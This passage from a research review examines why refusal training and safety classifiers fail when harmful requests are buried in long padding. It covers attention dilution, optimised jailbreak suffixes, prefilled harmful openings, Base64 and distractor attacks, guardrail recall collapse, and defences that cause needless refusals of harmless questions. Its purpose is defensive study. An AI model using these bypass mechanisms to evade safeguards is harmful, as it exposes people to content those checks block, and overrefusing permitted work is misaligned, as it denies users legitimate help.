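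This ratio is not the attention share, and ordinary dilution would not change it. The softmax divides every weight in a head by the same total, which cancels when one weight is divided by another. Thousands of extra tokens would lower the weights of the request and the puzzle by the same factor and leave the ratio as it was. The measured fall must therefore come from changed scores, which means that the last token's query matched the request less well, relative to the puzzle, after longer reasoning. (If Zhao and colleagues averaged the weights over heads before dividing, some of the fall could also come from heads losing weight at different rates.)

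The shift is small, equivalent to the request's scores falling by 0.18 points relative to the puzzle's, since ln(0.158/0.190) ≈ −0.18. It is evidence that attention moved from the request to the puzzle, which would not happen under the attention-share formula if scores stayed fixed. The ratio doesn't measure the dilution that the formula predicts, which alone could cut the request's attention share by up to a factor of four over the same range. The result also covers less than a tenth of the 47,000-token range over which the refusal component fell.

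Attention maps for ten attack prompts come closer to measuring the share of attention on the harmful request. When Qwen3-14B began a harmful reply, most of its attention was on the harmless reasoning and little was on the request. But a very long stretch of text will collect a lot of attention in total even if each token gets very little. The maps also don't include similar prompts that the model refused, so the same pattern could be present when it refuses.

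The best measurements of the share come from guardrails, where Chen and colleagues found that the harmful span had a larger total share when repeated throughout a 32,000-token text than it had at 250 tokens.

### Removing attention heads

Zhao and colleagues tested whether attention to the request affects refusal by switching off some of the heads in layers 15 to 35 whose attention ratio fell most as the reasoning grew. The number of heads is 60 in the paper's text but 6 in the figure captions. Removing these heads weakened the refusal component more than removing the same number of random heads. The chosen heads in layers 15 to 23 had a larger effect than those in later layers. This suggests that the model gathers information about the request before the final layers, where the refusal component is strongest.

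This is causal evidence that the chosen heads help produce the refusal component. It doesn't establish Zhao and colleagues' further conclusion that their attack works by undermining these heads. Removing a head removes everything it does, while dilution only changes where it attends, so the experiment leaves open how much of the head's contribution is lost during an attack. It also measured the refusal component and not the replies, so it doesn't show how often the model would have complied.

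Random heads are also a weak control. A head's attention to the request can only fall noticeably if the head was attending to it in short texts, and many random heads probably weren't. The chosen heads might therefore matter more simply because they attend to the request. A fairer comparison would use heads that attend to the request just as strongly in short texts and keep doing so as the text grows.

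A more direct experiment would restore attention instead of removing it. Researchers could leave the long reasoning in place and set each head's attention to the request back to its level at 1,000 tokens. If the refusal component and the refusals returned, lost attention would be a sufficient explanation. If they didn't, the long text would also have to act in some other way, for instance through the negative component u.

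### Losing attention without long padding

A model can lose attention to a request even when the added text is short. Hu and colleagues call this "attention slipping" and measure it with an attention rate, calculated separately for each head:

attention rate = attention share with the added text / attention share of the request alone

Both shares measure attention from the last prompt token, just before the model writes its first output token. A rate of 1 means the added text did not reduce the request's share, and a rate of 0.3 means the request kept 30% of its original share.

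The experiment used 100 AdvBench requests, a fixed suffix length of 60 tokens and 2,000 optimiser steps. On Gemma-2-9B, the median attention rate across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 at the end. It also fell sharply on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The suffix had the same length throughout, so length can't explain the fall from 0.8 to 0.3. If the request's own scores stay the same, the attention-share formula implies that at a rate of 0.8 the suffix adds a quarter as much to the softmax total as the original prompt does, because 1/1.25 = 0.8. At a rate of 0.3, it adds about 2.3 times as much. The optimised suffix therefore adds about nine times as much as the initial one, and an attacker would need about 560 tokens of the initial kind to match it. A short suffix can draw as much attention away from the request as long padding does if its tokens score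 highly enough.

Hu and colleagues found the same link between attention to the request and attack success in AutoDAN, an attack that refines readable prompts, and in many-shot jailbreaking. They replaced between 12.5% and 100% of the added text with the letter "x". The more of the added text they kept, the less attention the request received and the more often the attack succeeded. Two existing defences that alter the user's prompt increased attention to the request and reduced the number of successful attacks.

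These results are all correlations. Replacing a role-play scenario with a row of "x"s changes both its meaning and the attention it receives, and either change could make the model refuse again. The median is also taken over every attention head, including those that may have nothing to do with refusal. Hu and colleagues alter attention directly in their defence, Attention Sharpening, but they point out that this defence could stop an attack by concentrating attention on the added text instead of the request.

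### Blocking the flow of attention

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied more than 1,000 optimised suffixes on Gemma-2-2B. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they blocked the attention that carries information directly from the suffix to the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, and almost all the jailbreaks failed. Blocking the suffix's influence on other parts of the text had much less effect. With the direct path blocked, most attacks failed even when the model's reply already began with words of agreement, so the suffix does more than supply a compliant opening.

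The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts that contained the same harmful instruction, where one prompt had succeeded and the other had failed. Copying the attention outputs at the final formatting tokens from the successful prompt into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. The attention outputs at a few tokens just before the reply can therefore be enough to determine whether the model refuses.

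Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated how much each part of the prompt contributed to the attention output at the last token, taking into account the values as well as the attention weights. The optimised suffixes contributed about 1.5 times as much as other kinds of suffix, including a handwritten jailbreak. In one example, the harmful instruction's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated from about layer 15. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to dominate more, with a correlation of 0.55 in layer 20. The same trend appeared among prompts that the model refused, so the suffix's dominance isn't just a by-product of successful attacks.

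Blocking the suffix could have restored refusal for either of two reasons. The first intervention set the suffix's attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which shifted its attention weight to the rest of the prompt, including the request. It also removed whatever the suffix was adding.

Another of their interventions helps separate these explanations. They took the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the final tokens and cut them to a tenth of their size. They did this after the softmax, so the lost weight did not go back to the request. Attack success still fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma-2-2B, to 16% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and to 24% on Llama-3.1-8B. Later steps rescale the activations, which may amplify what remains of the request's signal. Still, the result suggests that these suffixes work partly through what they add to the last tokens, not only by drawing attention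 away from the request.

An optimiser selects suffix tokens for their effect on the model, while padding is ordinary prose. Padding may therefore do much less to favour compliance directly, and dilution could explain more of its effect. The equivalent experiment would make two separate changes to a successful context-dilution jailbreak. The first would stop the final tokens from attending to the padding, and the second would shrink the padding's contribution without returning its attention weight to the request. If refusal returned only after the first change, lost attention to the request would be the better explanation. If it returned after both, the padding must also be adding something that works against refusal.

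### Refusal in models without attention

Some kinds of model refuse without relying on attention. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) studied state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state that they update at each token. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary transformer, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, on the same prompts. They found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations and used it to map Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba. A rotation can't stretch the activations, so the method can't easily create a refusal direction that Falcon-Mamba didn't already have.

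| Target model | Output where they removed the direction | Attack success before | After removal | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | State-space layer | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent layer | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2 | State-space layer | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2 | Attention layer | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction raised attack success to 41.5%, and removing Llama's direction instead had about the same effect. The evidence from RWKV-6, another model without attention, is weaker because removing a random direction also had a large effect. In Zamba2, which combines attention and state-space layers, removing the direction was far more effective in the state-space layers. Models can therefore develop a similar refusal direction without attention, which is one way to bring information about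 a request to the point where the model replies.

Bosco and Srinivasan also tested the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in ordinary transformers, which is the part of each layer that processes each token's vector separately. They strengthened the refusal direction in the output of either attention or the MLP during a jailbreak that tries to fix the opening of the reply. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success fell from 27.5% to zero when they changed the attention output and to 2.5% when they changed the MLP output. On Mistral-7B, it fell from 100% to 85% with the attention change and to zero with the MLP change. These tests used only 40 harmful prompts each. With other settings, changing the attention output lowered Mistral's rate from 98% to 14%, so the first Mistral comparison doesn't show that MLPs matter more than attention.

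Strengthening a direction at some point in a model doesn't prove that the model computes refusal there. In a further test, researchers added the same direction by the same amount at different places in the model, and the results were nearly the same. On Mistral, for example, attack success was 15% when they added it to the attention output and 23% when they added it to the running total of all the layers' outputs, a difference that could be chance. The choice of activations used to calculate the direction mattered more than where they added it.

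In an ordinary transformer, attention has to bring information about the request to the last token, but MLPs may then strengthen, weaken or transform the signal. Ben-Tov and colleagues do not settle what role MLPs play, and Zhao and colleagues removed only attention heads. The refusal component could therefore fall because the model attends less to the request and later MLPs amplify the effect, or because MLPs respond differently to the same information when the text around it changes.

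Attention-free models can also test the dilution theory, because they have no softmax over the text. If harmless padding made them comply with plain requests as often as similar transformers do, loss of attention could not fully explain the effect. Bosco and Srinivasan added harmless sentences to prompts for Falcon-Mamba, but they tested a separate harm detector, not refusal. The detector's average score fell as the sentences accumulated. A version that gave most weight to the most harmful tokens hardly changed over 256 sentences, so the activations still contained signs of harm that averaging had hidden.

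### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model may represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, reports that a different Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Similarly, Bosco and Srinivasan could detect harm in Falcon-Mamba almost perfectly from one internal quantity, but holding that quantity constant did not change refusals.

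The order of the text matters here too, because padding can weaken the harmfulness signal at the request only if the padding comes first. The measurements on Qwen3-14B tracked only the refusal direction, at one token, so they can't show whether the model still represented the request as harmful. Tracking both the harmfulness and refusal directions as the padding grows, with the request in each position, would show where the failure begins.

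Refusal itself involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering harmful requests, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and other reasons to decline. On Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, though some pairs were close to 0. Yet adding any of the directions made models refuse more prompts of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal.

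Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts with other problems, such as missing information. The refusal component that Zhao and colleagues measured may therefore track safety refusals but not other kinds.

Separate directions for different types of refusal could help explain why GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as padding grew in the agent tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, which dilution alone would not predict. Long padding could weaken the signal for a safety refusal but also make the task seem unclear or impossible, which would strengthen a different refusal signal. GPT-4.1-nano's activations are not public, but researchers could test the idea by measuring each refusal direction separately in an open model whose refusals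 also rise with length.

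## Why does refusal training fail to cover long inputs?

The main explanation is that refusal training mostly pairs a short request with an immediate refusal, while models learn to work with long texts from other training. A model may therefore be able to find and carry out a request in a 20,000-token prompt without having learned to refuse one there. Shah and colleagues suggest this as one reason for NINJA's success, because the attack puts a long harmless text between the request and the reply, but they did not test the idea.

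*LongPO* (2025), for example, trains a model separately for long inputs. The model answers the same instruction twice, once with a long text and once with only the relevant part of it, and then trains on the difference between the two answers. This carries its short-input skills over to long texts. Refusals could in principle carry over the same way, but only if the training includes instructions that the model should refuse.

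### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The mismatch explanation goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two ways safety training can fail. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt puts a model's safety training in conflict with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. For example, a prompt may tell the model to begin its reply with words that a refusal would not naturally follow. This worked on GPT-4 for 22% of 32 prohibited requests, compared with 6% when the required opening was a neutral greeting.

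The second is mismatched generalisation, where a prompt takes a form that the model learned to handle in pretraining but that safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a way of encoding text as letters, digits and symbols. Encoded prompts succeeded for 34% of the requests on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3, but only 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually couldn't decode them. A more capable model can therefore be more vulnerable, and Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Longer context windows raise the same problem, since each extension creates a new kind of input for refusal training to cover.

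The attack most like padding in Wei and colleagues' study used "distractors", a row of unrelated requests. It succeeded for 44% of the requests on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude v1.3, compared with 3% and 0% when the requests were sent alone. They classify it as mismatched generalisation, but competing objectives may also contribute, because the distractors are instructions too and a refusal would leave those tasks undone.

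Plain padding contains no instruction that a refusal would violate, so mismatched generalisation explains its effect better than competing objectives. On-topic padding may involve both failures. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) classes claims of an educational or research purpose as competing objectives, because they appeal to the model's training to be helpful. The framing in a carrier article does the same, and educational padding may too. *Generalization Limits* also proposes that attacks a model resists separately can succeed together, because the combined prompt is further from the training examples. This could explain why meaningless text was so effective in Kim and colleagues' tests, which combined it with a jailbreak instruction.

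Mismatched generalisation is compatible with dilution. In the earlier worked example, the request's lead over the padding had to grow from 3.0 to 7.7 points to keep the same attention share in a text 100 times as long. If a lead of 3 points is enough for the model to refuse short prompts, further training on short prompts creates little pressure to increase that lead, whereas training on long examples would create more.

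A mismatch predicts that refusals will be unreliable, but not whether they will rise or fall. That fits the results of Hadeliya and colleagues, who found more refusals in one agent and fewer in another at the same length. But it makes the explanation hard to disprove by counting refusals. Wei and colleagues could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, because GPT-4 and Claude are proprietary. Retraining open models on long examples is a better test.

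### Do models still recognise the harm?

Models also become worse at finding harm in longer texts, which may be another reason they fail to refuse. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed toxic, offensive or hateful sentences with harmless ones and asked three small open models to list the harmful ones. When the models judged each sentence alone, they caught between 70% and 98% of the harmful ones, depending on the model and the type of harm. As the prompt grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens, they missed more, even though the instructions defined what to look for.

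In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests, the models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of the prompt. In Shah and colleagues' tests, however, Llama-3.1-8B refused requests least often when they came at the beginning. If both results hold for the same model, it can recognise an early request and still fail to refuse it, which would suggest that the weakness is in refusal training. The comparison is loose because Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested an earlier Llama model on insults and hate speech rather than on requests for help.

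### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusal training may also affect too little of the model's reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes, which they call "shallow safety alignment". Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

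Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base versions, which had no safety training, as each model predicted the tokens of a harmful answer. At each position they measured the KL divergence:

D = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v))

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the aligned and base models give to v as the next token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. D is zero when the two models agree. D was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would.

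Two further tests support this. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its reply had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When Qi and colleagues started the aligned models' replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

One explanation is that the training data rarely includes replies that begin a harmful answer and then refuse. People don't normally write example replies that way. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies, and once nearly all of these begin with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful opening.

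An attacker could exploit this with long padding that contains nothing harmful. When a prompt presents a long document and asks for something based on it, the reply normally opens with a title, a summary or a reference to the text. If the padding makes such an opening more likely, the model may skip the few tokens on which its refusal depends. Suppose a model's replies are harmful 2% of the time when they open with a refusal and 50% of the time otherwise. If the padding lowers the share of refusal openings from 98% to 60%, the share of harmful replies rises from about 3% to about 21%.

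The type of task also affects safety, which fits this account. With long documents, the 16 models that Lu and colleagues tested were safe in an average of 46.3% of question-answering cases, but in fewer than 30% of cases that asked for summaries, rewriting, brainstorming or new text. Those tasks lead more naturally to an opening that isn't a refusal. But the instructions also differed between tasks, so some may have been harder to handle safely. The opening also can't fully explain jailbreaks in general, because Ben-Tov and colleagues restored many refusals even after a reply had begun with words of agreement.

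A more direct test would force the reply to a padded request to begin with a refusal. If the model then stayed safe, the padding would be affecting mainly the opening of the reply. Another test would give padded requests to models whose safety training extends further into the reply. Qi and colleagues trained such models on examples that start with a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which made the models more robust to several attacks. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a harsher version that trains the model to refuse after the partial answer most likely to lead to further harm.

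*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a method that trains in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly, on average, as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe reply. The models also became more robust when an attacker supplied the start of the reply. These methods change what the model does after a bad opening rather than how it processes a long prompt, so they should help against padding only to the extent that padding works by causing a bad opening.

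### Training on long examples

If the mismatch explanation is right, adding long examples to safety training should reduce the failure. Huang and colleagues built LongSafety, a training set for this purpose, with about 17,000 examples averaging 40,900 tokens. Each example pairs a long text and a query with a safe reply. In five of the set's eight tasks, the text is harmless and only the query is a problem. These tasks are the closest match to context dilution. In two other tasks, part of the text is harmful, and in the remaining one, all of it is.

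They fine-tuned six small open models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens, for 1,000 steps of eight examples each. Most of the improvement came in the first 400 steps, or about 3,200 examples. They then tested the models on LongSafetyBench, which has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions with long texts. One option in each question is a safe, relevant response. The others usually represent misunderstanding the task, missing the relevant passage, or noticing the harm but responding unsafely.

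The share of safe choices rose in all six models, by 3 to 15 percentage points. When only the query was harmful, the average gain was 11 points. But Llama-3.2-3B fell from 52% to 43% when part of the text was harmful, although Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as covering every type of harm.

These gains could come from the content of the new examples rather than their length. To test this, Huang and colleagues made a version of the examples with the same queries and replies but without the long texts. They also tried two standard safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails. They mixed each set of safety data with an equal amount of general long-text training data.

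| Safety data added | Llama-3.1-8B, long texts | Qwen2.5-7B, long texts | Llama-3.1-8B, short attacks | Qwen2.5-7B, short attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.2% | 51.4% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 44.7% | 52.3% | 12.3% | 10.7% |
| BeaverTails | 46.4% | 50.8% | 2.9% | 7.8% |
| LongSafety without the long texts | 50.4% | 59.1% | 13.8% | 14.7% |
| LongSafety | 54.5% | 63.7% | 33.7% | 35.7% |

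In tests on long texts, the short version produced over 60% of the full dataset's gain in both models. Including the long texts in training added another four to five points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the extra gain appears in both models, so it is probably real. The mismatch in length seems to matter, but less than the choice of queries and replies.

Length alone does not easily explain two other results. The long examples improved safety against short attacks far more than the short examples did. One possible reason is that many short jailbreaks also surround a request with other text, so practice at finding the request helps at any length. Across the six models, the average gain was only about 1 point on the kinds of task included in training, but 12 points on the other kinds. If the training worked by covering missing cases, the gain would more likely be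 larger on the kinds it included. The models may instead have learned a general preference for the cautious option.

The benefit also held up better in some models than in others on texts longer than those used in training. Qwen2.5-7B kept a 15-point gain at 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's gain fell from 7 points at 32,000 tokens to 3 at 64,000 and 1 at 128,000, and that last gain could be due to chance.

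General ability did not decline. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by about half a point at most. Scores on LongBench, a set of ordinary long-text tasks, rose for all six models, so the models can't have started refusing long inputs indiscriminately. But needless refusals usually occur on harmless requests that look harmful, and these tests contain few of them. Lu and colleagues add that multiple-choice questions can't fully measure the safety of what a model writes.

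*Don't Walk the Line* (2025) lowered Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score from 0.16 to 0.03 with safety tuning, but only to 0.05 when it added 1,970 prompts of up to 1,000 words to the tuning data. The paper suggests that longer prompts make the training signal less stable. The added prompts came from a general question-answering dataset, so they may also have been mostly harmless, in which case the model practised answering long inputs without practising refusal on them.

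### Training against many-shot prompts

The largest gains come from training against a related attack, many-shot jailbreaking. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples of up to roughly 8,000 tokens each. Some were many-shot jailbreaks that ended in a proper refusal or a polite reply, and others were ordinary conversations and harmless pattern-learning tasks. At the longest attack length, the share of acceptable replies rose from 55% to 98% on new prompts from the collection used in training, and from 71% to 99% and 78% to 96% on two other collections of harmful questions.

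On 200 harmless requests that looked harmful, the tuned model refused significantly less often than the original, and it remained at least as likely to refuse truly harmful ones. This suggests that safety tuning doesn't have to increase needless refusals, although it greatly increased them in Fu and colleagues' study. The tuned model's style did get somewhat worse. In long harmless conversations, two judge models preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the tuned model's.

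Many-shot prompts imitate a conversation, using markers to show who is speaking. Half of the training attacks used the model's standard markers and half used invented ones. Ackerman and Panickssery report that without the invented markers, the tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They think this explains why Anil and colleagues had found fine-tuning much less effective.

Refusal training may not work as well against padding, because a model can learn to recognise the harmful examples that fill a many-shot prompt, and a padded prompt has none.

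### When training teaches the wrong cue

Training on attacks can teach a model to react to features that merely accompany them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, studied StruQ and SecAlign, two fine-tuning methods against prompt injection. They put two harmless questions from the same benchmark in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave these refusal rates:

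| Model and defence | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, none | 0.5% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6% | 90% | 14% | 66% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34% | 4% | 50% |
| Mistral, none | 2.7% | 2.3% | 24% | 16% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 14% | 34% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 6% | 74% |

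With a defence, the models refused the second question much more often than the first, in up to 90% of cases. The effect was smaller on 30 competition mathematics problems, where the models refused 13% to 40% of second questions. When a prompt contained five harmless questions, Mistral with StruQ was less likely to respond to each successive one.

Li and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning. In the training data, attacks usually come late in the prompt, so a model can separate them from harmless inputs by position without learning anything about intent. These defences are meant to teach a model to ignore instructions that a third party has slipped into later text, so some of the behaviour is close to what was intended. The refusal rates therefore don't apply directly to refusal training, but a model could learn a similar shortcut from it.

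Ordinary refusal training has similar problems. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that models learn to treat both the harmful and the harmless wording in prohibited requests as cues to refuse. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates each training reply into the statement of refusal and the reasons for it. Training on the reasons alone reduced needless refusals and rarely reduced safety. This suggests that the stock refusal statement itself encourages models to refuse too broadly.

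### What long examples need to vary

Training on long safety examples could teach the model new shortcuts. If 90% of the long examples end in a refusal, a model that refuses every long input will be right on 90% of them. To prevent such shortcuts, several features of the examples would each need to vary.

| If the long examples always have | A model could learn to | Training should also include |
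|---|---|---|
| A refusal as the reply | Refuse long inputs | Long texts with harmless requests |
| The request at the end | Check only the end, or distrust whatever comes last | Harmful and harmless requests at the start, middle and end |
| Padding unrelated to the request | Refuse when a request doesn't fit the text | Harmful requests in on-topic text, and harmless ones in unrelated text |
| A document on a sensitive subject | Refuse questions about that subject | Harmless questions about the same documents |
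| The same length | Behave safely only near that length | Texts from a few hundred tokens to the full context window |
| The same words introducing the request | React to the introduction | Many introductions, and requests with none |

Matched pairs are the most direct way to do this. For every long text with a prohibited request, the training set would include the same text with a harmless request in the same place. The model could then predict the right reply only from the request itself, not from length, position or topic. Huang and colleagues' mixture of safety data and general long-text tasks discourages a model from refusing everything long, but it doesn't pair harmful and harmless requests in this way. Li and colleagues recommend harmless examples that closely resemble attacks, though they say it is unclear how these would affect the balance between stopping attacks and answering legitimate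 requests.

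## Do separate safety classifiers also miss the request?

In addition to refusal training, many AI services use a guardrail to check the user's prompt, the model's reply or both. A guardrail doesn't carry out the request, so it doesn't need to trade safety against helpfulness. That should protect it from competing objectives, one of the two failures that Wei and colleagues described. It can still have the other, mismatched generalisation, because developers train and test guardrails almost entirely on short texts.

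### Thirteen guardrails and up to 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues tested guardrails on prompts and replies from 17 safety benchmarks, each labelled safe or unsafe. They placed these samples in harmless Wikipedia text at one of five positions, from the very start to the very end. The texts came in eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. Each sample appeared once in random padding and once in padding on a related topic. This made 30,400 texts, 3,800 at each length.

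To keep the padding harmless, the researchers discarded any passage that at least one of several guardrails flagged. These guardrails came from the same list as the ones under test, so some of the tested models had already labelled the padding safe. The padding may therefore push their verdicts towards "safe" more than ordinary text would.

The test covered 13 models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. Unsafe recall fell in all 15 configurations, by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts. Safe recall, the fraction of safe texts that a guardrail labels safe, fell by an average of only 1.3 points. The table shows nine of the configurations.

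| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 4,096 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 92.6% | 98.6% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
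| NemotronReasoning-4B | 77.2% | 23.5% | 14.5% | 89.3% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | 84.8% | 95.3% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 44.5% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |

Safe recall changed little on average because it rose in 11 configurations and fell in the other four. Where it rose, the guardrails became more likely to label any text safe. ShieldGemma, for example, labelled every text safe from 16,384 words onwards. In the other four configurations, 6.5% to 39.7% of the outputs at the longest length were not valid verdicts, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors whichever label was correct.

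WildGuard flagged only two of the 2,200 unsafe texts at 32,768 words, but almost 40% of its outputs at that length were invalid. Its safe recall implies that at least 37% of the unsafe texts received an invalid output instead of a "safe" label. A service that blocks a prompt whenever the output is invalid would have stopped those texts, along with many harmless ones. The longest texts, at roughly 44,000 tokens, also exceed the 32,000-token window of Mistral-7B, the model behind WildGuard. Neither problem explains the whole decline, since WildGuard's unsafe recall had already fallen to 14% at 4,096 words, which fits easily in the window.

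GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost the fewest points, 15. It is the largest model in the test and reasons before it answers, but neither size nor reasoning alone explains its result. LlamaGuard4, the second largest, fell to 7%. NemotronReasoning and GuardReasoner also write out their reasoning, and they lost 63 and 44 points.

### Length or dilution?

To separate the effect of dilution from that of length, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts by repeating the unsafe sample until it filled the whole length.

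| Average unsafe recall of the 13 models | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe sample in padding | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 points |
| Unsafe sample repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 points |

They conclude that dilution is the main cause and that length has a smaller, separate effect, perhaps because some texts approach or exceed a model's context window.

Repetition is an imperfect control, though, because it adds copies of the request as well as removing the padding. A 20-word request appears about 1,600 times in a text of 32,768 words. If length made a guardrail overlook 99% of the copies, it would still catch about 16. The repeated texts already scored nine points higher at 256 words, so extra copies seem to help. The 18-point fall may therefore understate how much length alone would harm the detection of a single request. It could also overstate the harm, because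 thousands of words of the same sentence are unlike anything in ordinary training data and could confuse a guardrail.

A better control would use long texts that are harmful throughout but not repetitive. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) comes close to this with a different kind of guardrail. kNNGuard compares a model's activations at the last token of a prompt with its activations on 50 allowed and 50 rejected examples, and scores the prompt by the labels of its nearest neighbours. Ronchetti used naturally long prompts from a content-safety dataset. The harmful topic ran throughout these prompts, and a separate text-similarity classifier detected it about equally well in the first, middle and last 256 tokens.

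The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When all the examples were short, the average AUROC on two small open models was 0.742 for prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for those over 1,000. Replacing the short examples with long ones raised the AUROC for the longer prompts to 0.722. So a guardrail can fail on long prompts with little or no dilution because its examples are short. This doesn't measure the size of the effect in fine-tuned guardrails, but it suggests that Chen and colleagues' control may understate the role of the length mismatch.

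### Padding as evidence of safety

The repetition test also can't show how padding causes a classifier to miss the request. Padding reduces the request's weight, but it may also count as evidence that the text is safe, and repeating the sample removes both effects at once.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) found signs of the second effect. The researchers studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software adds relevant documents to a user's question before a model sees it. They gave five guardrails 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed the verdict on 10.9% of the queries on average, and 72% of the changes were from right to wrong.

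A single passage caused most of the changes, and increasing the number to ten added few more. If dilution were the only cause, most of the changes should have come after the first passage. Each passage in this test has at least 1,000 characters, or about 250 tokens. With the earlier lead of d = 3, a 20-token request would keep 62% of a head's attention next to one such passage but only 14% next to ten.

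She and colleagues also tested 1,569 harmless queries that look harmful. The passages changed about 14% of the verdicts on these queries, but only a third of the changes were from right to wrong. So the harmless passages moved verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the query was safe, which hid some harmful queries and corrected some false alarms. They call this a "benign-context bias". This bias fits the rise in safe recall in 11 of the 15 configurations that Chen and colleagues tested. It also resembles the negative component u in the earlier formula for the refusal component.

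Simple fixes made little difference. More reasoning effort reduced GPT-oss-120b's rate of changed verdicts by only about 0.5 points. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced changes in three of the five models, but in four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes.

### From attention to score to verdict

Chen and colleagues measured attention inside six of the guardrails to see how padding changes a verdict. They took the attention from the last token of the prompt, where the guardrail produces its label, and divided it between the unsafe sample, the padding and everything else, such as the system prompt. As the text grew, the sample's average share fell by the factor of 3.0 to 5.1 given earlier, the padding's share rose, and the share of everything else fell slightly in most models. The attention the sample lost therefore went to the padding rather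 than to the system prompt or an attention sink at the start of the text.

The next step is the score. A guardrail gives each possible label a score, and the margin is the difference between them:

margin = score of "unsafe" − score of "safe"

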